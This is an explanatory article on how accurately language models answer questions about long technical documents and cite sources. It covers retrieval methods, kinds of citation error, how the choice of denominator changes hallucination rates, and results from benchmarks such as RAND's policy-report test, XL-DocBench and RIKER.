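# How reliable language models are on specialised technical material, and how to check their answers and citations

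## What is tested and how answers are scored

Large language models are programs that write text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on what is likely to follow the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People use them to help read long technical documents, such as policy reports, clinical guidelines, court decisions and research papers, and to find sources for a claim. To find out how far to trust the results, researchers ask the models questions with known answers and look up the sources the models cite.

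An engineer might give a model a 200-page report on a city's flood defences, ask twenty questions about it and get twenty fluent answers, each with a page reference. Some of the answers may be wrong, and the engineer can't tell which from the writing alone.

A report may be too long to fit in a model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. The model's answer has to fit in the window too. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of three-quarters of an English word per token, but the average varies between models. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens to about 750,000 words on some Claude models and about 555,000 on others. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, current Claude models have windows of a million tokens and accept up to 600 PDF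 pages in one request.

Vendors differ in how they convert context windows into pages. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages, while Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500. Both assume much less text per page than Anthropic's instructions for PDF files, which give a range of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text per page, plus an image of each page. At that rate, the engineer's report would be 300,000 to 600,000 tokens before the images. Under the rules in OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT Enterprise gives the model the first 110,000 tokens of a long document and leaves the rest in a search index, so the model would have only roughly the first 37 to 73 pages of the report in view. (OpenAI warns that these details may change, and the guide describes models with far smaller windows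 than the largest now available.) The model may also miss charts. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, it can read images in a PDF attached directly to the chat, but may not receive those in files saved to a project.

Even if all of the report's content reaches the model, it may use the wrong row of a table, or answer from general knowledge of flood defences where the report departs from usual practice. It may fabricate a specific answer when the report contains none, or answer that the report doesn't cover a point that is settled on page 160. Page references can also be wrong. A page number may match the PDF viewer's count but not the number printed at the foot of the page; The Decoder reported that Anthropic advises using the viewer's numbers. The cited page may also exist and cover the right subject but not contain the claim.

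### Where an answer comes from

A model can answer from memory, from a text that sits whole in its context window, or from passages that a search has found.

A closed-book question tests only the model's memory, meaning what it retained from training, because the model gets no document and cannot search. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls this parametric memory, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The ability to recite facts emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text.

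Researchers can put a whole text in a model's context window and give the model a document quiz, which is a set of questions, or of claims to judge true or false, whose answers are determined by the text. Even when the text fits, the model may not make good use of all of it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, and calls this "context rot".

Search is used when the material is too long for the model's context window, or when there is no document to give it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software cuts a collection into short chunks, a search step picks the chunks that best match the question, and the model answers from those. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *File Search pricing (retreive the docs info)*, quotes the former default settings of the company's search tool, which used chunks of 800 tokens and passed at most 20 of them to the model.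 That is at most 16,000 tokens, or about 5% of the engineer's report at the lower estimate of its length. If the sentence that answers the question is in the other 95%, the model has to guess or decline. In the set-up OpenAI describes for ChatGPT Enterprise, some models also run only one search per message, so an engineer who pastes in all twenty questions at once gets one search for all of them.

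The collection can also be the open web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguish models that run one query with built-in search from deep research agents, which run many web searches by themselves and write a long report with citations. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), these agents differ from ordinary RAG because they search the live web instead of a fixed collection, so nobody has vetted the sources in advance.

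These routes mix, and an answer's wording seldom reveals which one produced it, which makes marking difficult. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, a guide for people who build such tests, distinguishes an answer that is correct in general from one that is faithful to the document. If a patient's instructions differ from the usual guideline, a model that repeats the guideline gives a good closed-book answer but fails the document quiz. The patient needs the answer that matches their own instructions.

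### Four questions to ask of a citation

One check is whether the cited source exists. A citation to a work, court case or web page that never existed is a fabricated reference. Fabricated references can look normal, so a glance at the bibliography doesn't catch them.

*Are its details right?* A corrupted reference points to a real work but has the wrong author, title, year, journal or identifier. It can be hard to tell from a fabricated one. For example, a reference with a real title, two wrong authors and another paper's identifier could be classed as either. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) decides by whether the reference can still lead to a real publication. *CiteCheck* (2026) similarly separates minor corruptions, which preserve the paper's identity, from major ones, which produce a plausible citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Much of the literature calls both corrupted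 and fabricated references "hallucinations", so a count that includes wrong page ranges will be higher than a count of fabrications alone for the same bibliography.

One test is whether the link opens. A link may be dead because the page has gone offline or because the model made up the address. Rao and colleagues tell these apart with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They label a dead address stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it holds none. This rule is sensible, but the archive is incomplete, so a dead link to a real page that it missed will be labelled hallucinated. Pages that exist but block automated checks are harder to score. Rao and colleagues leave out addresses that return the standard "forbidden" code, whereas Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, give a link zero when the site blocks access.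 Many scientific publishers block automated checks, so the same working link to a journal article can fail in one study and be excluded from the other.

*Does the source support the claim?* This check takes the most work because someone has to read the source. An unsupported citation leads to a real source that does not contain what the citing sentence attributes to it. Onweller and colleagues ask first whether the page is on the same topic, then whether it supports the specific facts, numbers and dates. A page can easily be on topic without supporting those details. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, give an example from their own field. A model described a well-known set of test questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge and cited the right paper with all the details correct, but according to that paper, the answers must stay the same over time.

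A citing sentence can misrepresent its source without contradicting it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts misrepresentations into nine categories. A reader can spot some of them without understanding the subject: a changed number (the source reports side effects in 30% of participants, and the citing sentence gives 50%), a swapped name, a reversed finding, or a standard term replaced by a garbled synonym. Others require some understanding of the subject. The citing sentence may extend a finding about Twitter to all social media, or reduce a general result to a narrow one. The source may support only half of the sentence, or contain nothing on the claim. The ninth category is for errors that don't fit the other eight.

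Reviewers may be unable to access a source that exists, which isn't a failure of the citation. The expert reviewers in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), a test on the environmental assessment of products, had a separate label for such sources. A study has to decide whether to count these citations as bad, as good, or not at all. A citation that passes all four questions can still lead to a source that is itself wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* lists the reliability of the source as a further link in the chain, after the claim, the citation and the passage.

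### Marking the answers

Short quiz answers are easy to mark, but long answers are seldom entirely right or wrong, so researchers split them into atomic claims, single statements that a marker can check separately. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems* gives the example of an answer that says a tenant breached a lease in three ways: missed payments, lapsed insurance and an unauthorised sublet. If the documents support only two of these claims, the answer scores 67% when marked by claim, but zero from a strict marker who grades it as a whole.

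Splitting an answer into claims involves choices that the final percentage doesn't show. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. This matches how people tend to write, but it can mean that one reference has to support several statements. Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number their system could extract and verify, so claims the system couldn't verify are not counted.

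Marking reports with hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so the marker is often a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Its verdict depends on what it can read. Fan and colleagues built their judge to fetch full texts, including PDFs, because an earlier method relied on search-engine snippets, which may leave out the table or footnote that proves a claim. The judge used by Onweller and colleagues gives 1 if the source supports the facts and 0 if they are contradicted, absent or uncertain, so a claim that the judge can't settle gets the same score as an error. Judge models also tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions in a list and their own output, so careful studies compare a sample of their verdicts with human ones.

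### One quiz, several rates

The choice of denominator can change a result more than any of this. Suppose a document quiz has 100 questions, 80 of which can be answered from the document. The other 20 are about things it doesn't contain, such as the penalty for trademark infringement when the document is a residential lease. The right response to those is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the text has no answer. On the 80 answerable questions, a model gets 68 right and 8 wrong, and declines 4. On the 20 unanswerable ones, it declines 15 and invents an answer to 5.

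| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | (68 + 15) / 100 | 83% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 68 / 80 | 85% |
| Fabrication on unanswerable questions | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| Wrong among the answers actually given | (8 + 5) / (68 + 8 + 5) | 16% |

All four figures are correct for the same model on the same afternoon. The 83% counts a correct abstention as a correct answer, as *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) also does. The 85% leaves out the invented answers. The 25% is based on only 20 questions, so one more invented answer would raise it to 30%. The 16% comes closest to what the engineer needs, because it is the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong, but it depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If there were 80 unanswerable questions instead of 20, and the model still invented an answer to one in four,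 28 of its 96 answers would be wrong, or 29%.

Published definitions of "hallucination rate" widen the range of figures further. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, divides incorrect responses that are not refusals by all incorrect responses. The model gave 17 incorrect responses on the quiz, including 4 refusals of answerable questions, so its rate is 13 out of 17, or 76%. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, divides incorrect answers by all responses that were not fully correct, which gives 8 out of 12, or 67%, on the 80 answerable questions. Its net score, like that of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), penalises wrong answers but not abstentions.

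This last kind of rate is useful for measuring what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it does not measure how often the model is wrong. A model that got 79 of the 80 right and one wrong would score 100%, while a model that got none right, got 8 wrong and declined 72 would score 10%.

Other studies count by run, meaning one complete attempt at a task. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal agents, reports the share of runs with at least one hallucination. Because this measure counts a run with one kind of error the same as a run with ten, the paper also reports the share of applicable error types that occur in each run. The benchmark on environmental assessment prints an incorrect formula for its "hallucination rate". The formula has the number of *correct* citations in the numerator, so a model with flawless citations would score 100%.

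*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces the term "hallucination" to psychiatry and cites a survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. A common and workable definition is a statement presented as fact that neither the given text nor a real source supports. Even with this definition, the engineer's model could have a hallucination rate of 16%, 25%, 67% or 76%, depending on the denominator, so a rate is meaningful only if the denominator is stated.

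## Tests on real technical documents

Policy reports are hard to read accurately because so many of their findings come with a condition or a margin of error. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a quiz from reports by their employer, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The systems tested had to decide how far the source report supported each claim in the quiz, and they put only 48% to 54% of the claims in the right category.

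RAND's summary page gives that range. The finer detail comes from *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, an article about the report in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. ChatGPT-5.5 wrote the article, so it could contain the kind of error the report describes, but it agrees with RAND's page wherever the two overlap. Neither source names the language models inside the systems, so the scores are hard to compare with later ones.

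According to the article, 16 experts validated 240 claims about 14 RAND reports, using six categories of truthfulness. To see how the categories differ, suppose the engineer's flood report says that the city raised its north wall in 2019 and its south wall in 2021, and that the river authority wants the south wall raised further but the port does not.

| Category | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly true | The city raised the north wall in 2019. | The report says so. |
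| True by inference | The city raised the north wall before the south wall. | This follows from the two dates. |
| Partially true | The city raised both walls in 2019. | This is right for one wall only. |
| Divergent positions | The south wall needs to be higher. | The river authority and the port disagree. |
| Contradicted | The city has never raised the north wall. | The report says the opposite. |
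| Unsupported | The north wall came in under budget. | The report has nothing on its cost. |

An unsupported claim may still be true. The wall may well have come in under budget, but a reader can't cite this report as evidence that it did.

RAND tested three ways of giving a model the text. Ordinary RAG scored 48%. GraphRAG, which maps the people, places and programmes in a collection and follows the links between them to gather passages, scored 54%. A long-context system, which puts the text itself in the model's context window, scored 53%. When the researchers reduced the categories to true and false, the scores rose to between 75% and 80%.

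Part of that rise comes from having fewer categories to choose from. A random guess is right about 17% of the time with six equally common categories and 50% of the time with two. Some of the mistakes that disappear also mattered little, such as confusing explicit true claims with inferred ones. Even on the easier task, the systems got one claim in four or five wrong.

The scores are weak evidence of which system is best. With 240 claims and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 240), or about ±6 percentage points. GraphRAG leads the long-context system by one point, or two or three claims, which is too few to show a real difference. It leads ordinary RAG by about 14 claims. Both systems judged the same claims, so that lead could be real if their results seldom differed. But if only one of them was right on more than about 50 claims, a lead of 14 could easily be luck.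 Claims about the same report also tend to be easy or hard together, which makes the real margins wider.

Only 17 of the quiz's 240 claims were highly difficult, so a harder set would probably have produced lower scores. But the scores may also understate the systems' accuracy, because some of their "errors" may be defensible readings. The line between an inference and a partial truth is a matter of judgement, and RAND relied on individual experts' ratings without measuring how often two experts would choose the same category. If experts agreed on only 80% of claims, even a very good system would be unlikely to score much above 80%. Abdurahaman and colleagues call their testing preliminary and suggest trying newer reasoning models.

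### How a near miss arises

One claim in the RAND quiz was that several outcomes related to stress among teachers had all shown a statistically significant increase (one that chance alone would seldom produce). The report did not give that result for one of them, difficulty coping, so the expert classed the claim as partially true. GraphRAG classed it as true. An analyst who relied on that verdict would accept a sentence with a real source, the right topic and mostly correct content.

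RAG can lose a qualifier like this before the model reads anything. Suppose a report's summary lists four outcomes that got worse, and a note under a table 40 pages later marks one of them as not significant. The search step ranks the summary near the top because it contains nearly all the words in the claim being checked. The note, which may be no more than "n.s." beside a row label, contains almost none of them, so it isn't retrieved. The model then compares the claim with the summary and answers "true" because nothing in its context window contradicts the claim.

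Faithfulness, a common quality score for RAG, would miss the error too. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of questions about AI policy documents, computes it as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. An answer that repeats all four outcomes from the summary would score 100%, because the table note is not among the passages. A weaker version of the score, used in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), checks only whether the answer contradicts the supplied text. Every retrieval method scored about 0.90 out of 1, and the model scored 0.978 with no passages, because no answer can contradict an empty text.

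GraphRAG follows links, which brings in more of the distant passages but also a lot of irrelevant text. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) tested it on technical standards and found that it passed 11 to 15 chunks to the model, of which only 12% to 23% were relevant, or about two per question. The models handled the irrelevant chunks fairly well, and GraphRAG was the best method or tied for best when judged by the passages that the answers cited. But on DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, in three of four combinations of model and search method, its answers became less faithful as questions required longer chains of linked passages. The exception was one of the two combinations with GPT-5.4, the newer model.

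GraphRAG doesn't always beat ordinary RAG. On the medical questions in *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3 got 53.5% right with GraphRAG and 61.1% with ordinary RAG, whereas GraphRAG did better in RAND's test. With a combination of the two, DeepSeek-V3 got 64.7% right.

Poor retrieval can't fully explain RAND's results, because the long-context system had no search step that could have omitted a table note and still scored only 53%. The GraphRAG system may also have had the relevant passage about teachers in its context window and misjudged it.

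Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* attributes more of the problem to missing information. The researchers asked models to rate claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had already examined. They scored the results by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight however rare it is. The best set-up scored 0.90 when the models received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and 0.27 without them. The researchers conclude that the main limit is access to the right information, not reasoning. That may be true for this task, where a fact-checker had already weighed the evidence in those articles, but the teacher-stress claim required the model to weigh the evidence itself.

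### Documents of several hundred pages

*XL-DocBench* (2026) is a larger and harder test, with 1,519 questions on 331 documents, including annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines and technical manuals. The documents average 297 pages and about 227,000 tokens. 194 human experts checked the answers and marked the pages that support them. Nearly three-quarters of the questions need evidence from more than one page, and over a third involve a table, chart or figure. For 14% of the questions, the right response is that the documents contain no answer.

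The best system, SimpleDoc running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, got 44.0% right. SimpleDoc is a program that repeatedly searches a document for relevant pages and reads them. The best model without a search program was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 39.8%. Both companies have since released newer models. The table gives results for some of the systems. "Text" means the model received text extracted from the pages, and "images" means it received pictures of them. Coverage questions test whether a system has found every item that belongs in an answer, and counterfactual questions require it to rework a result under a changed assumption.

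| System | All questions | Coverage | Counterfactual | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 28.0% | 55.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text | 39.8% | 29.1% | 37.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 37.3% | 30.8% | 31.0% | 70.6% |
| MDocAgent with GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 30.8% | 48.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2, text | 30.9% | 25.8% | 13.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2, images | 22.9% | 12.6% | 5.2% | 88.3% |

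The systems were worst at keeping track of sets of items. No system got more than 31% of coverage questions right, and the best scores were about 36% for ranking items and for finding what is in one list but not another. If the engineer asks which pumping stations missed an inspection, the model has to find every station in the report, and one overlooked page makes the answer wrong. SimpleDoc's 55% on counterfactual questions suggests that calculations were easier once the system had the right pages.

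GPT-5.2 reading page images had the highest score on unanswerable questions (the last column) but the lowest score overall. It did well on unanswerable questions mostly because it seldom found an answer to any question. A program that always replied "not in the document" would get 14% of the whole quiz right, and more than half of GPT-5.2's correct responses in this mode were abstentions. It was right on only about 12% of the questions that had an answer.

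MDocAgent, another search program, handled only 22% of the unanswerable questions correctly, while GPT-5.4, the model it uses, handled 71% correctly when reading the text directly. *XL-DocBench* attributes this to the model's tendency to answer from pages that are only partly relevant. A tool that is better at finding answers can also be more likely to give one that isn't in the documents.

Every model tested on charts and tables as both extracted text and pictures did better with the text, and GPT-5.4 gained 10 points. Questions that span several documents were not harder for every model. GPT-5.4 got 43% of them right, against 37% of questions on a single document, though with only 165 multi-document questions the difference could be chance. All the models that read a document in one pass did worse on longer ones, including the two that can take in a million tokens. Tests on real documents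 can't isolate the effect of length, because a 1,000-page filing differs from a 100-page one in many other ways. Tests on documents written for the purpose do this better.

The 44% is not the success rate a typical user should expect, because *XL-DocBench* removed 585 of the 2,104 expert-approved questions as too easy. If SimpleDoc had also answered all of those correctly, it would have scored about 60%.

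### Plainer questions about World Bank documents

Scores are much higher when the questions are simple. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested a RAG system that the United Nations International Computing Centre had built on World Bank documents. The system runs on Apertus, an open Swiss model, and the researchers also tested GPT-5 with the same search set-up. On 189 questions that each asked for one fact from one document, GPT-5 was right 85% of the time and Apertus 69%. On 136 questions generated mainly to require several passages, GPT-5 was right 86% of the time and Apertus 59%.

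GPT-5 scored higher even though it is older than GPT-5.2, which got 31% on *XL-DocBench* when it read the text. A vendor could truthfully advertise either score, but the difference in models can't explain why the older one did better. Most of the gap must come from the questions, the length of the documents and how the models received the text.

The wrong answers from Apertus show what errors to look for. When asked what financing the World Bank had approved for Madagascar, Comoros and Mozambique, it gave Madagascar the $5.4 million that belonged to Comoros, gave Comoros the $125 million that belonged to Mozambique, and made up $170 million for Mozambique. Two of the three amounts were in the documents, so a reader who searched for them would find them and might not notice that they belonged to other countries. In an answer about a hotel project in South Sudan, Apertus listed two loans of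 $3.75 million each and gave the total as $3.75 million. Another answer claimed there was no reference to an approval for a digital project in Sierra Leone, although the approval was in the source document.

An automatic measure of each answer's similarity to the reference answer barely detected these mistakes. Apertus scored 91% and GPT-5 92% on the single-fact questions, because an answer that names the wrong countries but uses the right vocabulary is still similar to the reference.

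Dandapani and colleagues also asked 496 questions that were on topic but had no answer in the collection. GPT-5 declined 72% of them and answered the other 138, while Apertus declined only 23%. One question was about a livestock project in Nigeria that the collection does not cover. GPT-5 replied that the material contained no description of the project. Apertus described a different Nigerian project and cited a real file.

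### Who writes the quiz

Experts are expensive, so all three studies had models draft at least some of the questions. RAND used OpenAI's o3 to write the first claims, but Abdurahaman and colleagues report that automated methods struggled to produce complex, high-quality ones, and experts had to revise or replace many of them. *XL-DocBench* kept 1,519 of 3,550 machine-written candidates. Dandapani and colleagues kept 136 of the 414 drafts for their set of mainly multi-passage questions, after removing those with an unclear subject, an answer the text did not support, or two unrelated questions in one.

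The most common reason for rejecting a draft question in *XL-DocBench* was that it could be answered without the document. The researchers gave each draft to a judge model without any of the document's text and rejected it if the model could work out the answer from general knowledge or from hints in the wording. For example, a model that has never seen a surgical guideline will correctly answer "Does the guideline recommend hand-washing before surgery?"

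Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, make the best case for automatic quizzes. Their software cuts a document into sections, has a model list the topics in each section, and then has it write one difficult question per topic. They gave a range of models both these quizzes and human-written ones based on the same texts. For multiple-choice questions, the two kinds of quiz ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation. For open-ended questions, the correlation fell to 0.61. In a separate trial that used textbooks to imitate six subjects of an established exam for language models, the correlation was 0.83.

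This conflicts with RAND's experience less than it seems to, because Majurski and Matuszek gave the models no document to read. Their questions are closed-book, and a good one can be answered from general knowledge. The *XL-DocBench* filter is designed to remove such questions. Their result supports using a machine-written quiz to rank models by what they know about a field, but it is little evidence on whether such a quiz can rank them by how carefully they read a report. A quiz can also rank models correctly while its scores are too high. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the questions, it included so much detail that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek say that their method does not yet suit the most capable models.

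The answer keys have errors too. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 questions from the textbook trial by hand and found 111 completely correct, so a model that knew everything would still lose several points. In 16 of the 120, the textbook did not fully support the question and answer. One key gave "chromium oxide" as the film that protects stainless steel, but the textbook says only "an oxide layer". A chemist would accept the key, but the model that wrote it added "chromium" from memory, which is the kind of mistake a document quiz is meant to detect.

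Results are less reliable still when models also mark the answers. At a 2025 workshop, teams entered models to write questions, answer them and mark the answers. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, report that simple automatic measures rated all the question sets about equally, although people judged some of them to be much worse. The organisers also paired a question about how bacteria produce insulin with a text about a Czech political party's election committee, which didn't mention insulin. The instructions were to answer from the text, but one model explained insulin production from memory, and the marker, Google's Gemma 3, gave it 95 out of 100.

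### What the leaderboards count

Two companies publish rankings of leading models on specialised texts. The launch figures below date from late 2025, so they cover older models than *XL-DocBench* does.

Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, launched a new version of its leaderboard in November 2025. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology, and about half of the articles are complex. One is a manual on how an electronic device starts up. Vectara's detector scores every summary from 0 to 1, and a summary counts as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

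These rates are the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported statement. If each statement had a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 20 statements would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. A model that writes longer summaries therefore has a higher rate, even if its statements are just as likely to be supported. Vectara allows summaries of up to a fifth of the article's length, which may be one reason rates rose with longer articles. The rates leave out articles that a model declined to summarise.

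Google's FACTS Grounding test uses documents from medicine, law, finance, technology and retail. The tasks include summaries, questions and rewriting, but none require mathematics or complex reasoning (Google DeepMind, 2024). A response counts as accurate if it addresses the request and the document supports everything in it. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Grok 4 54.7%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. So even without complex reasoning, about three in ten of GPT-5's responses failed. The documents in both leaderboards are at most 32,000 tokens long, about a seventh of the average length in *XL-DocBench*.

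Both rankings depend on an automatic marker. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) compared a judge model using a FACTS prompt with one that also used answers people had already marked, and found that the second matched human marking more closely. So small differences between models could come from the marking.

A larger difference between two Google models is harder to explain that way. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Grounding, but 13 points higher (76.4% against 63.2%) on the closed-book part of the wider suite that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced. The newer model was better at answering without a source document but worse at keeping to a document it was given, so its higher overall score would have misled someone choosing a model to read reports.

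## Tests on documents written to have known answers

A quiz on a real report can give a misleading measure of how well a model reads. The answer key may contain mistakes, the model may have seen the report in training, and a judge model may give credit for an answer that came from memory. Testers can avoid these problems by inventing facts and then writing documents that contain them. They know the right answers for certain, no model can have learned the facts in advance, and a simple program can mark the answers.

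In an early test of this kind, *REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), people wrote the documents. The researchers paid a contractor to produce nearly 18,000 articles of about 1,000 words each on invented people, places and events, such as a cyberattack on a university that doesn't exist. Other workers wrote five questions on each article after reading only an automatic summary of it. About a fifth of the questions had no answer in the article, which gave the researchers unanswerable questions that a reader might really ask.

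The researchers tested 18 models, most of them on both these invented articles and TriviaQA, an older quiz with source texts from Wikipedia. Every model that took both did better on TriviaQA. A second experiment suggests that the models answered its questions from memory, though the questions may also be easier. When the researchers tested some of the models without the source texts, TriviaQA scores hardly fell, and those of OpenAI's models rose slightly, while scores on the invented articles were poor. A good TriviaQA score is therefore little evidence that a model can find answers in a text.

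Monteiro and colleagues released the articles in stages, with the last set due in June 2025, to keep them out of training data for longer. Newer models may have been trained on all of them. Each article also took a person at least an hour to write and annotate. A program that generates new documents on demand avoids both problems.

### How RIKER builds a quiz

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes such a program, RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating). It starts with a database of invented facts about a property business. The database records each building's owner and tenant, the rent and start date of each lease, and which optional clauses the lease has or lacks. The names come from shared pools, so the agent who arranged a lease also appears as the author of field reports about it and as the subject of a staff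 evaluation. If the program drew every name at random, the documents would contradict each other. For example, one department might have two managers, and nobody could work out which manager had written the most evaluations.

Next, the program turns the database into documents by filling in templates for leases, field reports and staff evaluations. It varies the tone, the order of the sections and the standard wording. No language model writes any of the text, because some models do better on text they generated themselves.

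The program then draws questions from the same database, at twelve levels. Questions at levels 1 to 4 need one document, those at levels 5 to 10 usually need several, and those at levels 11 and 12 have no answer.

| Level | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stated fact | What is the monthly rent? |
| 2 | A simple inference | How long is the lease, given its start and end dates? |
| 3 | An optional section | What is the pet deposit? |
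| 4 | Several conditions | A fact that depends on two clauses of one lease |
| 5 | Counting | How many leases does this landlord have? |
| 6 | Adding or averaging | What is the total monthly rent of all the leases? |
| 7 | Comparing | Which of two landlords has more leases? |
| 8 | Listing | Who are this landlord's tenants? |
| 9 | Linking facts | When does this landlord's most recent lease end? |
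| 10 | Dates | How many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024? |
| 11 | Something that appears nowhere | A question about a landlord who is in none of the documents |
| 12 | A detail that one document lacks | What is the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause? |

Level 11 questions use names from the unused part of the pools. These names look just like the real ones, but any specific answer about them is a fabrication. In level 12, the lease exists and other leases in the text have pet deposits, so a model may give a figure from another lease instead of making one up. RIKER counts both kinds of wrong answer in its fabrication rate.

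Each question also specifies the format of the answer, such as a number on its own. The marking program compares the reply with the database, ignoring the order of items in a list and differences in number formatting. The same reply always gets the same score, which isn't true of a judge model.

Roig tested whether scores depend on the particular documents by generating four sets of the same size and giving them to four models. The two best models' scores varied by only 1.5 percentage points between sets, and the weakest model's by 6.1. But all four sets came from the same templates, so this doesn't show how the models would do on other kinds of document. The templates leave out scanning errors, technical jargon and sources that disagree, and they have little room for the half-true claims that caused trouble in the RAND test. Roig accepts that a good score doesn't guarantee success on real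 documents, and argues only that a system that can't find facts in tidy invented documents will fail on real ones.

### Fabrication rates at three text lengths

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with RIKER. The test used 172 billion tokens because each model answered the questions eight times at each of four settings, on texts of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Only 26 models could handle the 128,000-token texts, and only 11 could handle the 200,000-token texts.

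At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions. Most of the other good models did so for 5% to 7% of them, and the median model for about 25%. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | not tested |
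| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B (July 2025 version) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

These rates are best cases because, for each model and length, Roig chose the setting that gave the least fabrication, which a user could not know in advance. The lowest rates also rest on few errors. The percentages are consistent with 126 unanswerable questions asked eight times each. If so, GLM 4.5's 1.19% is 12 fabricated answers out of 1,008, and as few as two difficult questions could account for all 12.

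The number of questions matters more than the number of repeats. The 2025 tests had only about 11 unanswerable questions at the shortest length, each asked eight times, and Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated answers 41% of the time. With the larger set of questions, its rate was 7%. The repeats had made the first figure look more reliable than it was.

No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but only two of the seven that were below 10% at the shortest length were tested at 200,000. GLM 4.5 was among the five that weren't. Of the two that were, Qwen3 Next 80B exceeded 10% by a quarter of a percentage point.

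GLM 4.6 was the other, and it went from about 7% to about 70%. The share of facts in the text that it found also fell, from 95% to 58%. Trying it on a short document would have given no warning of this. Roig saw a similar collapse in the 2025 tests, so the problem wasn't limited to one set of documents, and GLM 4.7 had a milder version of it. The cause is unclear, and could lie in the models or in the software that runs them. The software can make a large difference. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, fabricated answers to 14% of the unanswerable questions on AMD servers and 6% on Nvidia ones, and Roig suspects that the two groups ran different versions of the same program. For other models, the make of the chips hardly mattered.

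Most models fabricated more on longer texts, but the size of the increase varied widely. MiniMax M2 fabricated about as often at 128,000 tokens as at 32,000. A few weak models fabricated less on the longer text, though most of them also got fewer answers right overall. A model's advertised context window and its score on a text of another length are therefore both poor guides to how much text it can handle reliably.

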